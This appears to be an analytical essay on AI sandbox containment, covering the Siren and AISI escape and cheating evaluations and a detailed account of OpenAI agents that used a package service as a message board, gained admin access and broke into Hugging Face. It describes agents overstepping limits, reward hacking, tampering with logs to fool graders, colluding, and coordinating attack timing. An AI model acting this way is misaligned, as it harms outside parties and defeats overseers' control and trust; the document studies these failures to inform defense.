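Copies of a model become harder to contain when they can affect each other. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, considers this problem using the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents used a shared package service as a message board and divided up the work. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, says he is mostly refereeing arguments made by others.

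In a passage that Willison quotes, Green argues that both halves of a worm, a program that spreads between machines without help, now exist. They are text that takes over any agent that reads it and an agent that will carry the text to another agent. Agents isolated in separate sandboxes had found that they could leave instructions for one another in the shared package cache, and the instructions changed the recipients' behavior. Green also cites evidence from OpenAI's alignment researchers that models will pass on self-replicating prompt injections, though he says nobody has yet seen one in the wild.

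Green then asks readers to replace the cache with email, Slack, WhatsApp or shared documents, and the training runs with personal agents such as Meta's Muse (*How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes its safety design). He concludes that personal agents already have the ingredients a worm needs.

Two models in separate sandboxes can cooperate by leaving messages in a shared cache, even if both sandboxes enforce their policies correctly, because writing text there doesn't violate those policies. Separating each agent from the host machine therefore doesn't separate the agents from each other. The models can communicate in plain English, whereas two static exploits could cooperate this way only if their authors had agreed beforehand on the message format and on what each program would do when it received a message.

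People who trust well-built sandboxes have a good answer for training runs, which is to remove the shared cache, as OpenAI did. It is harder to remove the channel between personal agents, because their job is to read and reply to other people's messages. A conventional worm has to find its next machine, often by trying many addresses, but a personal agent may already have its user's contacts. The agent's developer can filter what it reads and require approval for what it sends, but filters still let some attacks through, and a worm makes a new attempt with every message it sends.

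## The case that willingness to cross the boundary matters as much as ability

The first two views are about an occupant that tries to get out. A coding agent is usually trying to finish a task like fixing a bug or configuring a server, and it may work for hours without testing the sandbox's limits. The problem arises when the task needs something the sandbox blocks, such as a file, a password or a network connection, and the agent finds a way to get it. People who hold the third view think today's models are mostly neither passive code nor committed adversaries. They want to know how often a model crosses the boundary when its task needs something blocked, and why.

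In a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe the model had dangerous, coherent goals. But it had seen the model take misaligned actions, meaning actions its developers or users would not want, to finish difficult tasks. Greater ability doesn't necessarily prevent such actions. More capable models make fewer obvious mistakes, but Anthropic notes that they are also better at getting around restrictions nobody thought to write down.

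### Willingness as a factor in the risk

For a harmful crossing to happen, the sandbox must have an opening with something useful behind it, the model must try to use the opening, and the attempt must succeed. Let *o* be the probability of such an opening in a given session, *w* the probability that the model tries when there is one, and *a* the probability that it succeeds when it tries. The expected number of crossings in *N* sessions is

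*N* × *o* × *w* × *a*

Because the factors multiply, making a model ten times less willing prevents as many crossings as making its attempts ten times less likely to succeed. People who trust well-built sandboxes would point out that willingness makes no difference if *o* is zero.

Testers have to measure ability and willingness separately. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, built SandboxEscapeBench to test whether a model can break out of a container. The results give little evidence of whether a model would do so unasked.

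Sometimes a model can already cross the boundary, and whether it does depends only on its willingness. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag task on a simulated network with internet access switched on, as was then standard in its cyber tests, so the model could reach the internet without breaking out of a sandbox. In 9 of 43 runs it went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI has since stopped enabling internet access as standard, but many coding agents can't do their work without it.

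### Siren

In November 2026 Anthropic published Siren, a test of whether models are willing to escape a sandbox. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes giving models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish. Anthropic now runs Siren on new Claude models before releasing them.

In *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, Faisal (2026) describes Siren's 26 environments, which include containers and virtual machines. The bait is a credential, a file or a service that resembles the internet. Nobody tells the model that it may leave the sandbox, but the prompts add pressure, such as a deadline or a warning about the consequences of failure. These elements combine into more than 1,700 fixed scenarios, so every model faces the same test. A hardened outer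 sandbox surrounds the weakened one to protect real systems, according to 杨 (2026) in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a Chinese news report.

Anthropic separately measures whether an agent reaches outside its sandbox, whether it uses outside material, and whether that use is misaligned. Suppose an agent has to install a package, its sandbox has no internet access, and a misconfigured connection leads to a package server outside. Trying the connection counts as reaching outside, and downloading and installing the package counts as using outside material. The use is misaligned only if no reasonable reading of the task allowed it, so an instruction giving the agent full control of the machine might make the download defensible.

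The four newest models, Mythos 5.2 and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku versions of Claude 5.5, reached outside in 21–32% of scenarios, but their rate of misaligned use was 0.6–1.6%, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1. All six models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products. Faisal also reports a separate evaluation with more than 1,800 scenarios. Mythos 5 used outside material in 39% of them, compared with about 3% for Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 and about 5% for Sonnet 5.5.

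Lost ability probably does not explain this drop, because Anthropic had weakened the sandboxes on purpose and the newer models still often reached outside. More plausibly, they found the bait and declined to use it. Anthropic has not fully established why. According to 杨, its researchers think training may have helped, through both the examples that models learn from and practice tasks that reward staying within limits.

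The gap between reaching and misusing also suggests that some of the reaching was ordinary troubleshooting. A programmer whose download fails often checks whether any connection works. In a real system, though, even a failed escape attempt can do damage, such as the first host crash in the Trail of Bits test.

### Rules, authority and deadlines

Anthropic also changed the prompts and tools to see what made models reach outside the sandbox. Faisal reports some of the effects in percentage points (a fall from 30% to 7% would be 23 points), but the effect of stating the rules is a proportion of each model's original rate.

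| Change | Effect on reaching outside |
|---|---|
| Removing deadlines and warnings about cost | At most 6 points |
| Removing text that gave broad authority or asked for a thorough search | Down 23–26 points in five of six models |
| Adding a tool for reporting weaknesses | Down 7–33 points |
| Naming the type of sandbox and stating six rules | Down 68–96% |

One of the six rules told the model to stop and say so if the task needed something it had not been given. 杨 reports that with the rules in place, the four newest models crossed the boundary in at most about 2% of scenarios. The reporting tool gave models an alternative to exploiting a weakness or abandoning the task.

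These results are more consistent with a model that misjudges what it is allowed to do than with one determined to escape, which would have little reason to obey a list of rules. They are also in some tension with earlier containment theory. Babcock and colleagues wanted to keep an AI ignorant of its container, but Anthropic's models reached outside less often when they had more information about theirs. Secrecy hinders a hostile model, but explaining the limits helps a model that would comply if it understood them. A developer who isn't sure which kind it has can state the rules without revealing weak points, as OpenAI already does in Codex.

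Anthropic's third mitigation was auto mode, which checks an agent's actions before they run. *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails* (Cross, 2026) reports that auto mode blocked 96–100% of misaligned-use cases in offline replays. Because the replays tested the check on recorded actions, they can't show what the model would have tried next if it had been blocked.

When the stated rules, the reporting tool and auto mode were combined, models reached outside the sandbox in 0–3.7% of scenarios. Misaligned use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5. Anthropic still warns that these measures do not replace configuring a sandbox correctly and patching its flaws.

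### Cheating in the UK institute's cyber tests

Anthropic built Siren, which covers only Anthropic's own Claude models. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) covers models from several developers. In AISI's cyber tests, a model has to find a flag hidden in a simulated environment by hacking within a set scope. AISI counts it as cheating when a model goes outside that scope or breaks a rule to take a shortcut, whether or not the model means to deceive anyone. None of the prompts told models to cheat.

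AISI used another AI model to review the reasoning and actions in each run. It checked this monitor against cheating that people had found by hand, and it treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. Every model tried to cheat in some runs. Common methods were searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that were not the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. Some models attacked the system they were running on.

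More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often. AISI concludes that the details of training matter a great deal, not just capability. This finding independently supports treating willingness as separate from ability. As with Anthropic's security tests, the cheating rates are weaker evidence about ordinary programming.

Misunderstanding explains only part of the cheating. When AISI questioned models afterward, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and some may have thought it was allowed. But in other cases, a model wrote in its reasoning about whether an action would be cheating, then took it anyway. Mythos 5 also sometimes acted recklessly in pursuit of a user's goals, and Anthropic's analysis of its internal workings indicated that it was aware of transgressing. Clearer rules may not help much in such cases.

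Not every known case involves a model that is trying to finish its task. Anthropic's alignment researchers also describe agents that act against a user's instructions for motives of their own, such as protecting another model. People who hold the third view therefore have to say that models are "mostly" task-driven.

### Impossible tasks and rewarded shortcuts

A configuration mistake made one of AISI's tests impossible to solve. The model kept looking for a way to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against a less secure system.

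OpenAI found a similar pattern when it investigated the July incident. Its models were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the benchmark's 898 tasks, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. OpenAI calls these unsolved tasks a significant factor in leading models to probe their sandbox. It also found that participation rose when it let models reason longer, so some of the effect may come from agents spending more time on hard tasks.

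Training had also rewarded some of this behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to set a social media post's last-updated time to a particular value, which the interface didn't allow. The agent discovered that its browser had full administrator rights, used them to change the time, and received a reward. Rewards make a model more likely to repeat whatever earned them. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs used to make the model mainly responsible for the incident.

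Some of the models also tampered with their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from the automated graders. OpenAI saw little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. The tampering is more adversarial than a misunderstanding, although the deception still served the task.

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task while taking ExploitGym. The baseline used the short, generic system prompts (standing instructions to a model) that OpenAI gives its research models. With the harness and system prompt from a released product, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100. Codex's prompts encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

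OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and gives no baseline rate alongside the result. One passage of its report attributes the reduction to the ChatGPT harness and another to the Codex harness. The harness and the prompt changed together, so the result can't show how much of the reduction came from the wording alone. The effect is in the same direction as in Siren. Both results suggest that a rate measured on a bare research model can be a poor predictor of how the same model behaves inside a product, and that internal testing without the product's safeguards may be riskier than product use.

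OpenAI also tried auto-review on records from the incident. Auto-review is a Codex feature in which a second model examines commands that need extra permissions. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested.

### Low rates across millions of sessions

People who hold either of the other views can object that even a low average rate produces many cases of misuse at scale. Suppose a company's agents run ten million sessions, one in a thousand has an opening that leads to something useful, and the model misuses it 1% of the time. That would produce 100 cases of misuse, compared with 2,580 at Mythos 5's rate of 25.8%. The newer model is better, but the company may still find 100 cases unacceptable, and a sandbox with no openings would have had none.

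The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and Siren can't supply a real one. Anthropic warns against reading Siren's rates as real-world frequencies, since it designed the scenarios to tempt models and ran them without product safeguards. *When an agent can escape, the interesting part* (claudenews, 2026), a pseudonymous commentary, argues that the temptations are still familiar from real work, where agents also run into missing credentials and dead ends. These points can both be right, because Siren may roughly show what a model does when it meets such a temptation but not how often it meets one in real work.

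Even a result of zero doesn't rule out misuse. By a common statistical rule of thumb, if 1,700 independent trials produce no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ 1,700, or 0.18%. At that rate, the example would still include about 18 cases. Siren's scenarios also share 26 environments, so they are less informative than 1,700 unrelated ones.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for serious cases in about 481 million of its own transcripts from tests, training and other sources. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and no others as severe.

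That is one incident per 120 million transcripts, but in most of those transcripts Claude had little or no opportunity to reach an outside system. In the smaller set of security tests that Anthropic reviewed earlier, about one run in 23,500 involved an attack on a real system. A rate therefore means little without the number of opportunities the model had. Anthropic says that in all four incidents Claude kept to the exercise it was given, and that in some it tried to stop the task. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

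A separate review of recent internal evaluations found no case in which a model broke through Anthropic's sandbox tooling to reach outside resources. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that models did use various misconfigurations, but without compromising any outside system. This is consistent with a model that uses an opening it comes across, although the review relied on automated monitors, which may have missed some cases.

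An average rate also leaves out how much damage each case does. Anthropic divides the risk of a deployment into the likelihood of a failure and the harm it could cause, and says safeguards and training have steadily reduced the likelihood. The possible harm grows as agents become more capable. If a new model crosses the boundary a tenth as often but does twenty times as much damage each time, the expected harm doubles. AISI warns that the consequences of cheating could get worse even if the rate stays the same.

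Siren's rates also don't apply when someone directs the model to cause harm. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, Claude nearly always sent out the credentials, because the prompt told it to. A model that is very unlikely to take credentials on its own initiative can still follow an attacker's instructions.

People who hold the third view can accept all this, because they don't propose replacing sandboxes with good behaviour. If 100 cases remain, that is a reason to close more openings. Where a coding agent needs a permission it could misuse, the remaining protection comes from the model's own restraint and any monitoring around it.

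### When a model suspects a test

A low rate of boundary crossing could also mislead if the model behaved well only because it suspected a test. Siren is open to this objection because a useful password next to a broken sandbox can look like a trap. Its analysis covers evaluation awareness. According to claudenews, Anthropic cautions that newer models may have become more careful because they suspect they are being tested.

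Suspicion of being tested would have to be very common to explain the whole improvement. Suppose a model suspects a test in a share *q* of scenarios and never misuses anything in those scenarios. If its overall rate of misuse is *r*, its rate in the remaining scenarios is *r* ÷ (1 − *q*). cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Mythos 5.2 scored high on evaluation awareness in 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural audits. If *q* is 43% and *r* is 1%, the rate without suspicion is about 1.8%. For that rate to match Mythos 5's 25.8%, the model would have to suspect a test in about 96% of scenarios.

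The 43% comes from other tests, though, and Siren's baited sandboxes may be easier to recognise. The calculation also assumes that scenarios that don't make a model suspicious are as tempting as those that do. The newest models reach often, which is weak evidence that they aren't constantly suspicious, because a model that was sure it was in a trap and wanted to look good might have stayed inside. But such a model might also have reached if it thought that only using the bait would count against it.

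At least one recent model cheated much less when told it was being tested. In a tentative experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a baited task saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%.

XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behave better because of improved training or because they are aware of being evaluated. If training is the cause, their low rates of crossing the boundary in tests should largely carry over to real work, but if they behave better because they are aware of being evaluated, a sandbox in real use may have to contain a model that is much more willing to cross the boundary than its test results suggest.

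## Do models keep probing a sandbox across runs and weeks?

On April 20, 2026, an AI agent wrote an unexpected file to a software package service inside OpenAI's research network. OpenAI did not cut its agents off from that service until July 20. In those three months, agents used it to exchange notes and reach the internet, broke into Hugging Face, and took control of some of OpenAI's servers.

This probing was the work of many separate runs, though from a distance it looks like one intruder's sustained attempt to escape. A run is a session in which one copy of a model works on one task, and the runs that investigators have described lasted hours or days. Whether models can keep probing a sandbox for weeks therefore depends largely on what carries over from one run to the next.

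### From a blocked spreadsheet to the break-in

The first escape attempt OpenAI describes happened on May 8, during a training run. OpenAI had unintentionally given an agent an impossible task. The agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive, but its sandbox had no internet access. After reasoning for a long time, the agent tried to exploit a request-forgery flaw in the package service, which lets someone make a server fetch an address on their behalf. The attempt failed but left a file on the service.

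On May 12, an agent in another training run needed a protein database file it couldn't reach. It guessed that another agent might have the file and left a note on the package service asking for it, though its reasoning shows it didn't expect this to work. The next day, other agents probing the service found such notes and began adding their own. The login OpenAI had given them for installing packages also let them write files, so they didn't need to exploit anything.

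By May 26, agents had reached the internet through a request-forgery flaw, with some help from the notes. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access and an agent using this improvised message board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the people who led the response to a later security alert did not know about the board or what it meant.

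On June 26, agents taking the ExploitGym benchmark used an authentication flaw to become administrators of the package service, and created accounts there that could outlast their runs. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route into other systems, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents kept their administrator access for another week, until their traffic crashed the service late on July 4.

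Responders only then discovered that agents had taken over the service. They shut it down, revoked the agents' credentials and brought a rebuilt version online on July 6. The rebuild closed the known route to administrator access and, as a side effect, erased the notes. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on July 7. Just after midnight on July 8, agents were back on the internet. Later that day they found a new way to leave one another notes.

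On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. On July 11, agents used a file-disclosure flaw and then a code-injection flaw to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. They went from a single server process to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They kept copying private data and source code until July 13, when Hugging Face shut them out.

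Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts linked to the package service, and on July 20 investigators connected this activity to the Hugging Face break-in. By then, agents had also gained full administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

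### Three kinds of persistence

*Persistence within a run* means that one agent keeps trying after it fails. *Accumulation across runs* means that later runs benefit from what earlier ones left behind, whether or not anyone left it on purpose. *Deliberate slowness* means that a model holds back an action it could take now because it expects a later or more gradual attempt to work better or attract less attention. This incident provides plenty of evidence of persistence and accumulation, but very little of deliberate slowness.

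The best evidence on what the agents were thinking comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three researchers, from the AI evaluation group METR and the safety lab Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, mostly from July 7 to 13. The transcripts included the models' reasoning.

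Many of the runs lasted several days. The agent that started the main July message board discovered early on that it could write to the package service. Seven hours later, it concluded that its task was impossible because the flaw it was supposed to exploit could not reveal the answer, and it posted a request for ideas. This agent persisted for a long time, but it was still working on its original task.

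OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these evaluations, but only about 1,200 used the board. Roughly 700 of those took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

### What carried over between runs

Notes were the most direct way that work carried over from one agent to another. The board's founder gave a file of its findings and unfinished projects to a new agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent then organised work by hundreds of other agents. It didn't have to rediscover what the founder had learned, and the effort continued although no single agent had the budget for all of it.

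Some agents deliberately worked to benefit runs that would outlast their own. Wijk and colleagues found agents near the end of their budgets volunteering for experiments that could ruin their own chances, so that others could learn how the benchmark's scoring worked. A few left scripts that reported back to the board after their own runs had ended. These agents planned beyond the end of their runs, but over hours or days rather than weeks.

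Accumulation doesn't require that kind of planning, however, because later agents can use what earlier ones left behind even if the earlier ones didn't expect anyone to find it. On July 19, in a separate evaluation, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI points out that they didn't need a hidden program to keep their access open, since they could generate new credentials whenever they wanted.

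Training can also carry behaviour forward, because a trick that reinforcement learning (training by reward) has strengthened can reappear in later runs without any note to explain it. The model mainly responsible for the break-in was in training during May and June, when the message board and the forbidden internet access were both available. During one of its training runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this probably made a message board a more obvious idea in July.

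The July 6 rebuild erased the old board, which accidentally tested how much the notes mattered. By the end of July 8, agents had set up two new boards about five hours apart, and the founder of the second didn't know about the first. The agents therefore seem to have been inclined to create such boards, rather than following a plan inherited from their predecessors. Training may have produced that inclination, but copies of one model, stuck on similar tasks and able to reach the same service, might also have arrived at the idea independently. Two of them separately invented personal mailboxes on the board within about five hours of each other.

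Deleting notes from a company's own systems may not delete them everywhere. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes 18,000 messages that self-identified OpenAI agents posted to a German wiki over six weeks. They used 3,700 names, which may not correspond to 3,700 agents. The messages included test answers and ways to get around sandbox restrictions.

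According to Fortune (2026), researchers found signs that OpenAI employees had probably learned of the wiki activity and shut the agents down. Reuters (2026) reported that agents had used more than ten other websites for unauthorised communication. This activity was in some ways more like spam and did not amount to hacking. But a public page can stay online through repeated rebuilds inside OpenAI, so a later agent with internet access could read it.

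### Were the agents being careful?

The agents were far more conspicuous than an intruder trying to stay hidden for weeks would have been. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over five days, including 7,677 on July 11 alone, or one every 11 seconds on average. On the message board, agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. They had already crashed the package service once and set off several alerts. During OpenAI's cleanup on July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories used for messages.

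When models tried to hide their cheating, they were nearly always trying to hide it from the automated scorer. They also reasoned often about getting past automated security checks. In the examples Wijk and colleagues saw, this reasoning was short-sighted, and agents dealt with a check when it blocked their next step. However, noze's summary lists cleanup among the activities of the final day at Hugging Face, so the agents paid some attention to what they left behind.

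A few cases come closer to deliberate slowness. On July 13, agents had an attack on OpenAI's package service ready shortly after 3 a.m. and explicitly held it until other agents signaled them. They carried it out more than five hours later. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent asked the others to hold while it prepared to copy data, and some reasoned that they should wait for its permission. These agents could clearly delay an available action, but their stated reason was to coordinate with one another, not to wait for the defenders' attention to fade.

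In another case, an agent considered keeping a method to itself for a while, because widespread use might lead someone to fix the flaw. This is the closest the published evidence comes to an agent waiting to avoid a response. Wijk and colleagues consider it a weak example, and a fix was unlikely to come soon enough to affect that agent.

Other agents were impatient. One gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal, then went ahead when nobody replied. Another set a six-minute deadline for an action, and a hesitant agent went along with it despite having recognised that the action was unauthorised.

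The noise is strong evidence against a careful group effort, but weaker evidence against any one of the 1,200 agents being careful, since one quiet agent would be hard to notice among so many noisy ones. It also doesn't show whether these models could be quiet if they had to be, because being noisy had few consequences for them during most of the three months.

### Why they kept going

OpenAI identifies four patterns behind the incident: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on one another's goals. Reward hacking means earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software package without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the testing interface, copied the original into its answer and received a high reward.

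ExploitGym gave a model with these habits many reasons to use them, because no model had ever solved about a fifth of its tasks. Wijk and colleagues cite a higher estimate from the benchmark's creators, that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. OpenAI had also trained its research model to be highly persistent, and gave some agents a far larger reasoning budget than its released products allow. An agent that keeps working on an impossible task will eventually run out of legitimate things to try.

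Much of the later effort came from a mistaken belief about scoring. Within hours of starting the main board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the flag by exploiting the intended flaw, so they spent days looking for a way to pass that check. OpenAI's version didn't include it, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting their flags.

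The two investigations differ somewhat on why agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report emphasises the search for solutions to the tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think most agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled about 60 as mainly seeking information about the scorer and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' transcripts. The researchers did not have time to check these labels closely, and the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Under either explanation, the agents were still thinking about the benchmark.

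This explanation also accounts for some of the persistence over weeks without attributing it to any model. OpenAI kept launching runs, and each new batch gave fresh copies full budgets, impossible tasks and the same package service. A person who had failed for a month might give up, but a new run has no memory of the failures and may find notes left by the copy that came closest to succeeding.

Task pressure is a weaker explanation for why agents sacrificed their own chances in order to help strangers. Some stopped reasoning about their tasks and pursued whatever access might be useful to the group. OpenAI suspects that training models to work in teams led them to cooperate even when they were supposed to work alone. If so, this habit could make accumulation across runs more common even when every task is solvable.

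### A defender's calculation

The earlier example of an alarm that can end a run is one case of a general formula. Suppose each probe of a sandbox has probability *s* of succeeding and probability *d* of triggering an effective response, meaning one that ends the probing before the next attempt. Suppose also that these probabilities are independent and never change. With probability (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*), a probe neither succeeds nor triggers a response, and the model is back where it started. If *P* is the probability that success comes before an effective response, then

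*P* = *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)*P*

and therefore

*P* = *s* ÷ (*s* + *d* − *sd*)

A probe that succeeds and triggers a response at the same moment counts here as a success, since the model has already got out.

| Chance that a probe succeeds (*s*) | Chance that it triggers an effective response (*d*) | Chance that success comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |
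| 0.1% | 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% |

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows how many probes OpenAI's agents made or how likely each was to succeed. The model's chance of getting out before defenders respond depends on the ratio of *s* to *d*. If only one probe in a thousand gets through the sandbox, but defenders also respond to only one in a thousand, the model has an even chance of getting out first.

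*d* depends on how often responders stop the run after an alert, as well as on how often the monitor raises one. If a monitor raises an alert on 1% of probes and responders stop the run every time, *d* is 1% and the model gets out before it is stopped 9% of the time. If they act on only one alert in ten, *d* falls to 0.1% and the model gets out first half the time. If they never act, it eventually gets out, however good the monitor is. On June 27, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert and the responders correctly identified the cause, but the run continued, so the alert didn't stop the agents.

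A response that only interrupts the probing is also less effective than it seems. In July, OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and restarted the evaluations, and new agents began probing again. If each restart gives the model an independent 9% chance of escaping, its chance of escaping at least once in five rounds is about 38%. To lower that chance, defenders have to remove the reasons for probing, such as the impossible tasks, or make the next round harder to escape than the last.

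Notes and leaked credentials that accumulate across runs help the model by raising *s*, the chance that each probe succeeds. If notes from earlier runs raise *s* tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, the model's overall chance of success rises from 9% to 50%. Making defenders ten times less likely to respond would have the same effect. Clearing old notes and revoking leaked credentials can therefore be as useful as better monitoring, even if no agent is planning ahead.

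The formula doesn't include time. A model that probes once a day has the same chance of success as one that probes every minute, unless going slowly makes a response less likely. Suppose going slowly cuts *d* from 1% to 0.1%. The model's chance rises to 50%, but it needs about 500 probes on average before it either succeeds or triggers a response, which at one a day takes more than 16 months. No run in this incident lasted nearly that long. Probing that slowly would help only if later runs continued the work, so a company that prevents progress from accumulating across runs also removes much of the benefit of going slowly.

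If agents had reported what others were doing, *d* would have been higher. A few agents declined to take part in the attack, and one vetoed a proposal to email a dataset's owner. But when Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts, they found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did.

OpenAI has since tried to make it more likely that staff respond to alerts. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Agents could still do a lot in that time, since on July 11 they took about 160 actions every half hour. The company says the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This is probably optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make the monitor better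 at catching such behaviour.

The probing continued after July. Green writes that in September OpenAI caught an agent reaching a remote chatbot and paused further reinforcement learning on its latest internal model. This time someone intervened, but only after the agent had found a way out.

### Evidence that would show a plan

To show that a model deliberately waited, investigators would need to find a run that discovered a usable opening, had the time and tools to use it, and held back because it expected a better moment. They would also need to find that this run or a later one acted when that moment came. If runs were only building on earlier attempts, each would use an opening as soon as it could, and later successes would trace back to notes, files or credentials that earlier runs had left.

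Telling these apart requires a complete record of every run, including runs where nothing seemed to happen. The record would include the time of each action, the exact model version, everything the agent had read from earlier runs, and its reasoning when it acted or held back. It would also include each alert and response, so investigators could check whether agents became quieter after defenders reacted. The written reasoning would not be enough on its own, because a model might hold back without writing down why.

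The published investigations fall well short of this. OpenAI set the scope of the independent review, which left out the May and June training runs and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the July 6 rebuild, and they had to estimate when individual actions happened because their transcripts didn't record the times. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the material, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack.

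How OpenAI selected the transcripts matters even more for this question. It found most of them by searching for agents that had used the main message board, and the rest by searching for signs of the intrusion. An agent that found an opening, told nobody and waited would probably not appear in either set, so the lack of such agents in the evidence is partly due to how OpenAI searched.

Researchers could fill some of the gap by giving the same model the same tasks with and without the notes from earlier runs, and by comparing versions saved before and after the May and June training. If probing fell sharply without the notes, accumulated information would explain most of it. If probing continued in the later version but not the earlier one, training would be the likelier cause. Researchers could also test for deliberate slowness by varying how quickly defenders respond and checking whether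 the model starts spacing out its attempts. Wijk and colleagues could not run such tests on the model mainly responsible because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident, even for its own researchers.

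## Would a coding agent wait for relaxed permissions?

OpenAI's agents got out mainly by exploiting flaws. A coding agent on a programmer's own computer may not need a flaw, because the user can loosen its limits with a keystroke. A model with a goal that its current permission mode blocks could in principle behave well until somebody switched to a looser mode.

### From approving every action to approving none

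Claude Code and Codex both offer a range of settings, from approval of most actions to no approval at all. These are the main ones in late 2026:

| Who or what limits the agent | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves most actions | Manual mode | Read-only mode |
| A sandbox, with free action inside it | Optional sandbox for shell commands, set to allow them automatically | "Ask for approval", the usual setting |
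| A second model reviews risky actions | Auto mode, the default | Auto-review |
| Almost nothing | Bypass permissions | Full access |

Manual mode keeps the approval prompts that Claude Code launched with. In auto mode, a second model called the classifier reviews actions in place of the user, but most edits inside the project skip this check. Codex's auto-review covers less, because it reviews only requests to go beyond the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says the feature replaces the reviewer without granting permissions.

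According to Anthropic's documentation, a Claude Code user can change the mode during a session by pressing Shift+Tab, and some approval prompts include an option to approve the command and turn on auto mode at the same time. The user can switch to bypass mode only if they enabled it when starting the session. Anthropic also began replacing Manual with auto mode as the default in August 2026. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) reports that Codex has dropped a policy under which only known-safe read commands ran without approval.

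The same model may therefore need a user's approval for every command in one session and run unchecked in the next. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, before the default changed, 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which lets commands run unchecked.

Strict settings are partly responsible for this. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes Codex users who grew frustrated with approval requests and switched to full access. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) likewise lists skipping all prompts as one way users avoided the constant clicking.

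### Waiting without a memory

A model that starts each session afresh can appear to wait for relaxed permissions without remembering anything between sessions. Suppose training has left it disposed to take some forbidden action only when restrictions are loose. It will work normally in every strict session and take the action in the first loose one. From outside, it seems to have been waiting, like malware that lies dormant until a trigger date, although no copy of the model planned beyond its own session.

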